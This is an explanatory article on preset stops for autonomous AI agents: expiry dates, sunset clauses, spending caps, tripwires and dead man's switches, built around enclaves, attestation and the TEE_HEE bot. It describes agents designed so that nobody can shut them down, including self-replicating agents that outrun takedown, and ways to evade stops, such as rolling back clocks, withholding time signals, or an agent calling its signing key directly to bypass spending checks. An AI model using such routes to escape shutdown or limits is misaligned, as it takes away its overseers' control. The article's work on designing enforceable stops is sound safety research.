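# Launch-time kill conditions, expiry dates and dead man's switches for autonomous agents

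## Agents that run without an operator, and stops fixed before launch

A preset stop, or kill condition, is a rule set before launch that shuts down an autonomous software agent when some condition is met, with no further human decision. The condition may be a date, an amount of money spent, a forbidden action, or a person's failure to make a scheduled check-in. Most software doesn't need such a rule because somebody can switch it off. Preset stops matter for agents whose builders have deliberately given up the ability to do that, and for agents that run for so long, or with so little supervision, that a person may not switch them off in time.

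Such an agent is built around a large language model, a program that continues text. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as this model plus a set of tools it may use. The agent runs in a loop. The model reads the transcript so far and writes some text, along with any requests to use a tool. The surrounding software carries out the requests, adds the results to the transcript and runs the model again. A tool can be a web browser, a command line, a social media account or a cryptocurrency wallet. A wallet is essentially a secret number, the private key, and anyone who knows it can spend the money. A model with a wallet and a few accounts, in a loop that restarts every half hour, can post, read replies and pay for things without anyone operating it.

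An agent's operator, the person or organisation that launches it, normally keeps a live stop, the power to halt it by command at any moment. Of the 30 deployed agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, while four act autonomously with no documented stop. Often someone other than the operator can also halt an agent. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) point out in *Trustless Autonomy* that the company that serves the model can do so by banning the agent's account.

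Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish two kinds of autonomy. One is acting on one's own perception and learning, which today's agents already do to a considerable degree. The other, which they call execution autonomy, is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Giving an agent a wallet does not give it execution autonomy, because the operator can still turn off the server, but a feature of the processor can provide part of it.

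### How an agent can prove that nobody is steering it

Observers usually cannot tell whether a human is writing an agent's posts. Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous on Twitter (now X) in 2024, as managing its own account and wallet. But according to the AI company Nous Research, people had to copy its text and post it by hand, and followers had to trust them not to change it. Grigor and colleagues cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Nobody can check whether a developer who promises to forget an agent's password has done so.

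The technical answer is an enclave, or trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose code and data the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The operating system can normally read every program running on a machine, but the processor blocks it from reading what is inside an enclave. Most phones use one to guard fingerprint or face data, and recent server chips from Intel and AMD have them too. Nvidia has offered similar protection on its AI chips since 2024, so a whole model can run inside, which slows a small model by under 7 per cent.

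Isolation alone convinces nobody outside, who cannot see what the enclave contains. Remote attestation fills that gap, and it works in a few steps:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
2. The program inside adds a brief message of its own, for instance a public key.
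3. The hardware signs the hash and the message together, with a signature that leads back to the manufacturer.
4. An outsider builds the program from its published source code, computes the hash and compares the two.

If they match, the outsider knows that this exact code is running in a genuine enclave and produced this message. If the program also generates its private key inside the enclave and never sends it out, no human ever sees the key, so anything signed with it came from the published code. The program's maker can give it orders only if that code provides for them.

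The last step depends on somebody reading the code, because attestation will certify a program with a hidden administrator command as readily as one without. What this field calls proof also rests on assumptions about the hardware. Allen and colleagues explain that enclaves defend against hostile software and were never meant to withstand a person with physical access to the machine; an attack called TEE.Fail exploits this with a device on the memory bus. Users therefore have to trust whoever guards the building, as well as the manufacturer, which could in principle issue false attestations. Processors can also contain mistakes. In 2022, researchers showed that a flaw in Intel processors, the ÆPIC Leak, let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone.

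An enclave also does nothing to keep a program running, since whoever owns the machine can cut the power. The first well-known agent of this kind came with an open admission of this limit.

### TEE_HEE

TEE_HEE was a Twitter bot built by members of Nous Research and of Teleport and Flashbots, two groups that work on blockchains and trusted hardware. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates its launch to 29 October 2024. The bot's makers wanted to show an agent with sole ownership of its accounts, and most of the engineering went into removing their own access to those accounts.

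The program inside the enclave operated a web browser. It prompted the developers for the address and password of an email account, with a provider they had picked because nobody can recover an account there after losing the password. It checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it generated inside the enclave. Then it logged in to Twitter, changed that password in the same way, pointed the account at the captured email address, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session that could let a human back in. It then obtained an access token, which let it post without driving the browser, and began tweeting every 30 minutes. It had generated the key to its Ethereum wallet inside the enclave at the start.

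The program reset the Twitter account's password, then immediately requested an attestation with the account's username in the message. A valid attestation containing that username therefore proved that the agent had taken over the account.

The language model ran outside the attested system, and the program reached it through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes queries to models. Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run the queries faithfully. The attestation therefore covered the accounts and the loop, but did not establish that the text came from the intended model.

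The developers kept two ways to intervene after launch. Seven days in, the program would print the account credentials to a log, and the administrator could use them to recover the account or hand it to a new agent. The developers also noted that they could stop the virtual machine. It had no administrator login, and stopping it entirely was the only thing anyone could do to it from outside. Because the program ran on a single computer, that was enough to end it.

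The timed release ended the agent's exclusive control of its account. It resembles an expiry date for the agent because it was automatic and nobody could hurry it, but the published design has no step that halts the loop or erases the wallet key. From the eighth day, a human could also post under the agent's name, and followers could no longer tell who was writing. The developers could halt the agent at any time by pulling the power plug. Doing so in the first week might have stranded the account, since the only password was inside the machine. That is a fair reason to want a timed release, but it concerns recovering property rather than stopping the agent.

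### The case for agents nobody can stop, and the objection

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people who had worked on deploying such agents and found that the main motive was distrust of other people. If the agent alone holds the keys to a fund, no insider can sell off the holdings and leave the other investors with the loss. Depositors also want to know that the agent has no back door. The interviews, with a small sample of people in the business, show what buyers want but not whether the agents provide it. Ritual's *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence*, a manifesto from a company that builds infrastructure for these agents, calls this property emancipation. An agent has it if no other actor can seize the permissions that give its decisions effect.

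In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) call an agent sovereign to the degree that no single party can override its continued existence. Sovereignty comes from the infrastructure an agent runs on, not from how clever or independent-minded it is. A capable agent on a rented cloud server is therefore autonomous but not sovereign, while a rigid set of rules on a blockchain can be sovereign without being autonomous.

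In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a self-sovereign agent as one that works without human oversight, covers its own costs, moves or copies itself between machines, and adapts when conditions change. They set out four levels leading to it. A Level 1 agent depends on a sponsor. A Level 2 agent pays for itself, but shutting down its only instance still disables it, however much money it has. A Level 3 agent starts new copies faster than anyone can take them down, and a Level 4 agent also rewrites its own tools and strategies. Qu and colleagues found no fully self-sovereign agents as of April 2026, but argued that the components to build one were already available. They expect some developers to want such agents for profit, because an agent that does not depend on a single platform cannot lose everything to one account ban.

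The objection to these agents is that nobody is accountable for what they do. Hu and Rong point out that the cable company cannot read the traffic, the computers that run the blockchain process every valid transaction, and the owner of the machine cannot see into the enclave. Each has a reasonable excuse for not taking responsibility, and a court cannot fine the agent because it is not a legal person. Language models also make mistakes and can be tricked. On Spore.fun, a platform where agents in enclaves issue their own tokens and spawn new agents, one developer told Hu and colleagues that adversaries had flooded an agent's Twitter feed with mentions of a token until the agent treated the token as its own.

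This is somewhat overstated as an argument about blame, because somebody launched the agent and that person can often be found. One developer Hu and colleagues interviewed assumed that whoever controls whether an agent keeps running is legally responsible for it. Qu and colleagues would let courts freeze an agent's assets while keeping its enablers liable, so that the agent's legal status does not shield them. The objection is harder to answer when it comes to stopping the agent, because a sovereign agent will keep running even if a court punishes the person who launched it.

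### Why a live stop weakens the proof

Hu and colleagues observe that keeping an off switch, the obvious remedy, defeats the purpose of running an agent without an operator, because it leaves a human in control. The power to halt the agent may seem too limited to matter this much, since the operator still cannot change any of its decisions.

The operator of an agent that settles disputes over money can bias the outcomes if he can halt it while it runs. If he learns of rulings before they take effect, he can let through the ones he likes and halt the agent before the rest do. Each ruling that stands is authentic, but the record as a whole favors him. He can also threaten to halt the agent if it rules against his friends. The threat can work even if the agent feels nothing like fear. If it is instructed to settle as many disputes as it can, being halted counts as failure, so it may change one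 ruling to be able to make the next hundred. Third parties can apply the same pressure through the operator.

Grigor and colleagues define an agent as fully independent of its host only if the host cannot significantly influence its decisions by covert means, including suppressing its outputs or manipulating their timing. Their own system proves that outputs are genuine but, by their account, does not meet this standard. TEE_HEE did not meet it either, since its developers could have shut it down before it posted any tweet they disliked.

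How much a kill switch undermines an agent depends on the agent's job. A bot that tweets loses little by having one, while an agent that holds other people's deposits loses most of its reason to exist. Spreading the switch among several people, as one interviewee suggested, makes abuse harder, but the switch still exists. Enthusiasts also want some way to stop agents. Ritual insists that a network must be able to revoke compromised programs.

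A preset stop is a compromise in which the developer writes the agent's end into the code before launch, where attestation covers it like the rest of the code. Outsiders can read when the agent will stop and check that the developer has no command to hasten or delay it. Because the developer has no discretion over the stop, they cannot use it as a threat. Hu and Rong call for related research into constraints that developers encode before deployment, and into ways of making such commitments credible and verifiable.

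Spore.fun has a working example of a stop fixed before launch. Hu and Rong report that even the developers cannot terminate its agents at will, but one developer told Hu and colleagues that the server stops running any agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. Such a rule prevents people from stopping an agent at will only if nobody controls the measure it depends on, and a large holder of the agent's token can push the price down by selling.

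### The parts of a preset stop

Every preset stop has four parts: a measurement, a threshold, an enforcer that compares the two, and an action. The enforcer may be inside the agent's program or outside it. Comparing the two cases shows why all four parts need to be stated.

| | TEE_HEE's timed release | Spore.fun's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Time since launch | Market value of the agent's token |
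| Threshold | Seven days | Two weeks of decline |
| Enforcer | The program in the enclave | The enclave server that runs the agent |
| Action | Prints the account credentials for the administrator | Stops running the agent |

By the definition given at the start, only the rule in the right-hand column is a preset stop. TEE_HEE's rule has the same first three parts, but its action hands over the agent's accounts and leaves the agent running. Even the action in the right-hand column may not be final if copies of the agent or its keys survive elsewhere.

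Preset stops come in five kinds. An expiry date fires at a given time or after a given duration. A sunset clause is an expiry date that somebody can extend, but only by making a new decision. A spending cap limits the money, computing or tokens (here the fragments of text by which model companies bill) that an agent may use, and works differently on agents that fund themselves from their earnings. A tripwire fires when the enforcer observes a specified behaviour or measurement, as on Spore.fun. A dead man's switch fires when a human's heartbeat, a periodic signal that the person is still there, doesn't arrive in time. Expiry dates and spending caps are general limits that apply whatever goes wrong, whereas whoever writes a tripwire has to guess beforehand what the trouble will look like.

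## Expiry dates and sunset clauses

An expiry date is a simple preset stop, but it depends on an accurate clock. The program checks the clock and exits if the date in its code has passed. This works on an ordinary server, where the person who set the date also controls the clock. But an agent in an enclave may be running on the machine of someone who wants to keep it going past the date, and that person can set the clock back.

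The limit can be a date or a duration. A date is harder to evade because attestation covers it, so anyone who relaunches the same code gets an agent with the same expiry date. A duration, like TEE_HEE's seven days, restarts with every launch unless the program has recorded its first launch where the owner cannot erase the record.

### Where an agent gets the time

Modern processors have a counter that ticks at a fixed rate. Programs in Intel's first enclaves could read it only by asking the operating system, which could return any number. Programs in later enclaves can read it directly. According to *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025), however, the operating system can still interrupt the enclave at any moment and change the counter during the pause. The owner could suspend an agent on its third day and resume it a year later with the count still at three days. Some machines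 have a separate security chip with its own clock, but an owner can misconfigure the chip to make the clock run up to 32.5 per cent slow, which would stretch a seven-day life to more than ten days.

Newer enclaves that hold a whole virtual machine protect the counter better. Intel's version raises an error if the host has shifted the counter, and AMD's keeps the count rising steadily whatever the host does. But these enclaves put far more code inside the protected area, which makes them harder to audit.

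A counter measures only elapsed time, so a program that must stop on a calendar date has to get the date from an outside source. Usually, the agent sends a random number to a time server, which signs it together with the current time, and the agent checks the signature. The owner can't forge the answer or replay an old one, but can hold it back, because all the agent's traffic passes through the owner's machine. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, points out that secure connections protect the contents of packets but don't prevent delays.

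A signed timestamp therefore proves that a given time has arrived, but not that the agent's expiry date hasn't passed since. To limit this problem, the agent can keep requesting the time and refuse to act without an answer. Suppose it allows itself ten actions per timestamp and makes one request at a time. An owner who holds back an answer signed just before the expiry date can get ten more actions out of the agent, even a year later, but the next answer will carry the true date and the agent will stop. Bettinger and colleagues describe an earlier system, T3E, that limits the uses of each timestamp in this way and stalls when they run out. The right limit is hard to choose, because a low one halts the agent whenever the network is slow and a high one allows more actions on a delayed timestamp.

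If an agent stops when it loses its time signal, its owner can end it by blocking the signal, which adds little to the owner's existing power to shut it down. More importantly, the company running the time server can end every agent that relies on it by signing a false date or going offline.

In *Triad*, Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023) had enclaves on several machines keep time together and consult an outside server only when their peers could not supply the time. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) showed that because each enclave adopted the latest time among its peers, one machine with a fast clock could push the others' clocks arbitrarily far ahead. Agents relying on them would then expire early. In the replacement by Bettinger and colleagues, enclaves compare clocks without copying them, and an enclave that fails the comparison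 gives out no time. The design tolerates hostile owners on just under half the machines.

A blockchain can also serve as a clock, since its participants add blocks at a roughly known rate, about one every ten minutes for Bitcoin. *Time-Lock Puzzles in Relation to Bitcoin* (Yu, 2018) describes a 2015 proposal of this kind. An agent could expire at a certain block height, which is the number of blocks so far. Faking new blocks takes a lot of computation, but the owner can keep the agent running by withholding the newest real ones from it. Withholding blocks fails if a contract on the blockchain refuses the agent's signature after a set height, because the contract runs outside the agent's machine and a delayed transaction arrives too late. Such a contract controls only the money or rights it holds, so a bot could keep tweeting after its wallet expired.

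The last source is a threshold service, a network whose members must cooperate to produce each signal. The best known is drand, run by the League of Entropy. Every few seconds its members jointly sign the number of the current round. Nobody can produce that signature early unless enough members collude to reach the threshold.

| Source of time | Whom users must trust | What delay or silence does |
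|---|---|---|
| Processor's counter | The chip maker and, with older enclaves, the machine's owner | A suspended agent's count can stand still |
| Signed time from a server | Whoever runs the server | The agent acts on an old time until its permitted uses run out, then stops |
| Blockchain height | The majority of those who produce blocks | An agent that sees only old blocks can overrun; a contract on the chain cannot |
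| Threshold service | Enough members to prevent collusion and keep the signals coming | Same as for a server, though one member's absence does not interrupt the signal |

### Timed release and time-lock puzzles

A threshold service can also release a secret at a set time, even if the agent has stopped running. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler) uses each drand signature as a decryption key, so anyone can encrypt a message that becomes readable at a chosen round. This would have removed TEE_HEE's risk of a stranded account. The enclave could have encrypted the new password to a round seven days ahead and published the ciphertext immediately, so the password would have become readable on time even if the machine had failed on the second day. Timelock encryption can't replace an expiry date, which has to cut off access rather than grant it.

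Timed release, which keeps a message unreadable until a set time, goes back to *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996). In one scheme, several trusted parties each publish a fresh secret at regular intervals, such as every hour, and the message can be read once enough of them have published the secret for the right hour. The other scheme, the time-lock puzzle, needs no trusted party. It hides the key to the message behind a calculation with a known number of steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't make the calculation finish sooner.

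The calculation is repeated squaring. The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product n. The solver starts from a number a and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, to reach

a^(2^t) mod n.

This result unlocks the key. To set a delay of T seconds, the maker chooses t = TS, where S is the number of squarings the solver's computer can do per second. The maker knows p and q, and so can compute the result without the wait by first reducing the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). The only known way for anyone else to use this shortcut is to factor n, which takes far longer than the squaring if the primes are large enough.

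Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* reproduces a small example with n = 11 × 23 = 253, a = 2 and t = 10. Starting from 2 and squaring mod 253 ten times gives 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The puzzle's maker, who knows the factors of n, can instead calculate that (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220, that 2^10 mod 220 is 144, and that 2^144 mod 253 is 71. This shortcut saves little work here, but with a 2,048-bit n the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications however large t is.

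In April 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, LCS35, to keep a time capsule at MIT shut for about 35 years. His talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* explains the estimate. A computer of the time could do about 3,000 squarings a second. He assumed that speeds would rise thirteenfold by 2012 and about fivefold again after that, so he set the puzzle at roughly 80 trillion squarings. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished them on 15 April 2019. He used an Intel chip of the sort found in consumer PCs, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. The computation took him three years and three months, according to the slides for Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). A team using programmable hardware finished on 10 May after two months.

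Fabrot averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, roughly twelve times the rate Rivest's forecast implies for 2019. The hardware team's 2019 equipment took 70 nanoseconds per squaring, or about 14 million a second, which was fast enough to open a 35-year lock in a single summer. Rivest commented that nobody had broken the puzzle's basic design, and that he had misjudged how long a single squaring would take.

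The puzzle can also finish late, because it progresses only while somebody is working on it. If Fabrot had started ten years later, his method would have finished ten years later. Rivest and colleagues warned of both problems in 1996. They preferred trusted parties where exact timing matters, and thought puzzles best suited to delays of under a month. For an agent's expiry, a puzzle is at most a backup way to recover an account if every time service has disappeared.

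### How long a life to allow

A reliable clock leaves the question of what date to set. A simple model helps. Suppose that an agent starts to fail at a constant rate of h per day, that nobody notices, and that from then on it does c dollars of damage a day until it expires on day T. The probability that it has already begun to fail by day s is 1 − e^(−hs). Multiplying by c and adding up over all the days from 0 to T gives the expected harm:

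c[T − (1 − e^(−hT))/h].

When hT is small, 1 − e^(−hs) is close to hs and the total is roughly chT²/2. Harm then grows roughly with the square of the lifetime, because a longer lifetime leaves more time for a failure to begin and more time for it to do damage afterwards.

If h = 0.001 (one failure per thousand days on average) and c = $1,000, a seven-day life has an expected cost of about $24, and a one-year life about $59,200. Running the agent for a year as 52 weekly launches costs about $1,270, or about 2% of the one-year figure, and loses almost no running time.

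This result depends on every relaunch starting clean. A weekly restart clears a corrupted memory or a bad instruction the agent picked up from a web page, but it doesn't fix a bug in the code or a stolen key. The Spore.fun agent that mistook a spammed token for its own would have encountered the same spam after a restart. If one failure in ten survives relaunching, the yearly cost rises from $1,270 to about $7,700, nearly all of it from the failures that survive. If every failure survives, the cost returns to $59,200.

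The model also assumes that harm stops at expiry, which is false if the agent has left copies or debts behind. And it assumes that harm builds up gradually. A short lifetime protects well against slow, unnoticed failures but poorly against sudden ones. An agent that loses the whole fund in its first minute does the same damage whether it had a day left or a year.

By this reckoning the best life is as short as possible, because ending an agent costs nothing. In practice it may be halfway through a job. An agent that has bought an asset and not yet delivered it leaves a customer out of pocket, and a long piece of research may have to start over. Let k be the average cost of each ending, including lost work and setting up the successor. The cost per day is then roughly k/T + chT/2, which is lowest when

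T = √(2k/(ch)).

With the same h and c, the best lifetime is ten days if an interruption costs $50 and about 32 days if it costs $500. Because the best lifetime grows with the square root of k, an operator whose estimate of k is off by a factor of four will misjudge the best lifetime only by a factor of two.

A designer can also lower k by giving the agent two dates, a first after which it accepts no new work and a second when it stops even if a job is unfinished. The gap between them should cover the longest job the agent normally takes on. The second date has to be firm, because an agent allowed to finish its current task could keep running indefinitely by never finishing it. Announcing the dates lets customers plan, but it also changes how they and the agent behave near the end, a problem that a later section covers.

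### Renewal as review or as routine

A fixed expiry date ends the agent even if everybody wants it to continue. Under a sunset clause, a named person or group can extend the date, for instance by signing a message that the attested code will accept. But if the agent settles disputes, a sunset clause, like a live stop, lets an operator make the agent's survival depend on its latest rulings.

An extension also differs from a relaunch because it leaves the agent's memory and any faults in place, so 52 weekly extensions without a check carry the same expected harm as a single one-year life. A sunset clause adds safety only if someone checks the agent and is willing to let it expire. A lease that continues as long as a person sends a heartbeat requires much less of that person, and belongs with dead man's switches. There is little evidence about how operators of agents make renewal decisions,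 but legislatures have been renewing temporary laws and agencies for decades.

The largest body of experience comes from American states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 states followed. Under these laws, a state agency closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. The review before that vote can be thorough. In Texas, the agency evaluates itself, a commission's staff analyse it independently, and the commission holds public hearings before making a recommendation, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026).

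These reviews did close agencies, mostly early on. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* cites surveys that counted 271 closures in the first six years and about 325 by January 1989, so more than four in five came in the first half of that period. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* puts the closures at about 13 per cent of the agencies reviewed, and describes the closed agencies in Texas and most other states as mostly minor. Florida closed 90 agencies and created 104. Twelve states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990, and all but one had legislatures with little capacity for such reviews. The Center for Effective Government reports that South Carolina abandoned the reviews in 1998 because they cost far more than they saved.

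The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study by Jones and Quandt, which used about 60 years of state data and found that the economic gains from sunset laws tapered off about five years after adoption. The proposed explanation is that the first reviews cleared a backlog, after which agencies learned how to survive and reviews became routine. The estimated gain, an average rise of 27 per cent in output per person within ten years, is hard to believe, and it shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states. The timing is more credible because agency closures followed the same course. There is also evidence that the laws have a lasting use. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared the fifty states' rules for reviewing regulation and found sunset provisions the most effective at reducing it.

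Elsewhere, reviews have often been cursory. British anti-terrorism powers must be renewed regularly, and PSA Parliaments' *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws* (2016) found that the House of Commons usually allowed ninety minutes for the debate. Thirteen MPs came to the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. When the House of Lords debated indefinite detention of foreign suspects in 2003, only four members spoke, including the minister who proposed the renewal, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018).

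*Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) covers nine countries and offers a reason why so few rules lapse. A deadline, meant to make a rule's supporters justify it, in practice gives them warning to organise. They know the subject and have something to lose, while those who would gain from repeal are scattered. An agent that has earned money for its token holders would have the same kind of defenders.

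The Israeli parliament is an exception, as most of its temporary laws did expire, according to *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017). However, Bar-Siman-Tov found little sign that these laws led to better regulation. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) found that governments add sunset clauses to get past objections and avoid scrutiny, and that bills with such clauses pass significantly more often. An operator could likewise promise an expiry date to win acceptance for an agent that people would otherwise reject, and then extend the date.

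Section 702, an American surveillance power, has been renewed repeatedly and has also lapsed. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that the renewals show how a deadline makes Congress deliberate. In June 2026, however, efforts to extend the power failed, partly because Democrats objected to the president's choice of acting intelligence director, which had nothing to do with how well the programme worked. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that a March court order would let the surveillance continue for another year anyway. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry to act. They were under much less pressure to decide because the surveillance had continued past the deadline.

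The figures from legislatures don't transfer to software. Closing an agency puts people out of work and takes a vote, while a software agent may lapse because one person does nothing, and its operator can replace it the same afternoon. The operator can also read complete logs, which no legislature has for an agency. But reviewers' attention probably fades in the same way, because that depends on the reviewers. A Texas agency comes up for review about once every twelve years. Someone who must approve an agent every week will make 52 decisions a year, nearly all the same, and will soon approve it without looking.

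The harm formula favours short agent lifetimes, but the record of sunset laws suggests that people review well only when they do it seldom and have enough time and staff. An operator can meet both needs by scheduling restarts and reviews separately. The agent restarts from a clean copy every week or so without approval, which fixes the faults that a restart can fix. Once or twice a year, the whole series of restarts ends on a fixed date unless someone who has examined the logs and the code decides to begin another.

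## Spending caps

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can spend before its expiry date. A per-transaction cap blocks any single payment above a set size, a period cap limits the agent's total spending per day, week or month, and a lifetime cap limits the total it can ever spend.

Only a lifetime cap ends the agent, because an agent that reaches a daily cap carries on the next day. A cap that resets limits the rate of spending but not the total. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system that refuses any request above $10 and any that would take the day's total past $100. Under those limits, an agent can spend $36,500 a year indefinitely.

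Period caps are easier to set than lifetime caps, because the operator only has to know what a normal day costs. Adding an expiry date also limits total spending, since an agent that can spend $100 a day for 30 days can't spend more than $3,000. If the daily count resets at midnight, an agent can spend $100 at 23:59 and another $100 two minutes later. A rolling window, which adds up spending over the previous 24 hours at each request, prevents this.

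### Checks before a payment

The enforcer of a cap on payments usually sits between the agent and the wallet's private key. The agent requests a payment, the enforcer compares the request with the owner's policy, and the key signs only if the request passes. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, a protocol for agents that handle their owners' money, makes eight checks in a fixed order:

1. The amount is within the per-transaction limit.
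2. The time is within the agent's permitted hours.
3. The recipient is on the approved list, if the policy has one.
4. The policy allows payments on this blockchain.
5. The policy allows this type of operation.
6. The agent has already made a successful payment under this policy, if the owner wants to review the first one.
7. The payment leaves a minimum balance in the wallet.
8. The payment keeps the totals for the day, week and month within their limits.

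A request that fails goes to the owner's phone, and the owner has 30 minutes by default to approve it. An agent without an operator would need a version that refuses these requests without seeking approval.

The last check also reserves the money. Suppose an agent has $100 left for the day and makes two requests for $80 at the same moment. If the enforcer checks both before recording either, both pass. AESP therefore checks the totals and reserves the amount in one step, during which it handles no other request. The reservation becomes a debit when the enforcer releases the signed payment, and lapses only if signing fails. AESP doesn't free the money just because a signed payment hasn't appeared on the blockchain, since the agent could still broadcast it later.

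Several details can still undermine the limits. AESP reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself, because a compromised agent could misdescribe them. It counts each currency separately, so an agent with a limit of 500 in each of two dollar-backed tokens can spend 1,000. An agent may also have several policies, and a payment needs to satisfy only one, so the most permissive one sets the limit. Most importantly, the agent must have no other access to the signing key. Wang acknowledges that an agent that can call the signing function directly can bypass every check.

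AESP has no lifetime cap. The policy Wang proposes for testing allows 500 units of currency a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. Over a year, the monthly limit is the strictest, capping spending at 60,000, whereas the daily limit alone would allow 182,500. Each policy can also have an expiry date, and the owner must personally approve any extension. With these limits, a policy that runs from January to June allows at most 30,000. Wang plans to test the checks with 1,000 unauthorised and 500 legitimate requests but has not yet reported results.

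### Agent Contracts

The cost of running a model is harder to cap than a payment, because nobody knows the exact price of a call until the model finishes writing. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a general format for limits on this spending. A contract is a list of seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The input | A code repository and the number of a proposed change |
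| O | The output and its minimum quality | A review that identifies 80% of issues correctly |
| S | The tools and skills the agent may use | Data analysis, but no payments |
| R | Limits on resources | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work, $5 |
| T | The start time and duration | 90 seconds from the start |
| Φ | The criteria for success | Every item processed, with accuracy above 95% |
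| Ψ | The conditions that end the contract regardless of success | Any resource in R used up |

The usual termination conditions are an exhausted resource, an expired time limit, an unrecoverable error, and cancellation of the contract by somebody outside. Any one of them is enough, so an agent with plenty of money left still stops if it has used all its permitted searches. Cancellation lets somebody stop the agent while it is running, so a designer who wants an agent that nobody can halt at will has to leave it out.

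An agent can issue contracts to sub-agents, but their combined budgets can't exceed its own. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. It applies at every level, so an agent can't enlarge its budget by creating more sub-agents. They suggest reserving 10 to 15 per cent of the budget for coordination and surprises, and returning any budget a sub-agent doesn't spend to a common pool.

A monitor outside the agent adds up the agent's usage after each action and stops the agent when it reaches the limit. (Stating the budget in the prompt may help a model use less, but doesn't bind it.) The monitor can't stop a model call part way, only prevent the next one, because the provider reports the total only when the call ends. An agent one token below its limit can therefore start a very expensive call, and ten agents working in parallel can start ten such calls. Limiting the length of the model's answer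 in advance reduces the possible overrun but doesn't set an exact ceiling on cost.

The largest cut in token use in Ye and Tan's four experiments came from a pair of agents, one writing code for 70 programming problems and the other testing it and asking for revisions. Without a contract, the pair had no token limit and up to six rounds, and used an average of 34,606 tokens per problem. With a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and with the remaining budget shown in the prompt, the average fell by 90 per cent to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60 to 52.9 per cent, which may be due to chance (p = 0.13).

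The token cap cannot have produced this saving, because the variance Ye and Tan report for the 70 runs under contract is too small for any of them to have reached 50,000 tokens. The saving came from the prompts, the limit on rounds, or a further limit on the number of model calls.

The delegation experiment tested enforcement more directly. Three agents, each with its own share of a token budget, researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. The allocated shares never added up to more than the total, but one agent with 40,000 tokens used 56,000, 40 per cent over its share, before the monitor halted it. This kind of overrun can happen when usage is checked between calls.

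The other two experiments measured how limits affect the quality of work. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with a short time limit and no extended reasoning solved 70 per cent, while agents with more time and more reasoning solved 86 per cent. In 24 crisis communication exercises, agents with a quality target and a limit on rounds used 23 per cent fewer tokens for work of similar quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its work and never submitted anything.

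### The $47,000 loop

Ye and Tan open with the story of a research system in which two of the four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025. The team learned of it from a $47,000 bill. The story recurs in articles about runaway agents, and Ye and Tan cite an article on the website Tech Startups. According to Goryachev, that article appeared on 14 November 2025 and reported an account by Teja Kusireddy. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story further back, to a post on Medium.

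ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the original account and attributes it to GetOnStack, a company developing a product to prevent such failures. ZenML warns that the account is partly promotional. The account's weekly bills of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 also total only $25,658, little more than half of the $47,000 it claims for the four weeks.

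The retellings disagree about what the team knew. ZenML's summary says nobody was monitoring costs in real time. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, from Data Party THU, says the team watched the bill climb, and TinyFish reports that they could see the problem but had no programmatic way to stop it. All three versions appear to go back to one account from a company with a product to sell, so the evidence for the sum is weak.

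A loop of this kind is still plausible. Based on the weekly figures, a lifetime spending cap of $1,000 would have halted the system by the end of its second week.

### A catalogue of overruns

Better evidence comes from bug reports. Khan (*Token Budgets*, 2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports from 2023 to 2026. Khan classed 63 as confirmed overruns, 28 as gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 as requests for a budget feature, and 5 as borderline.

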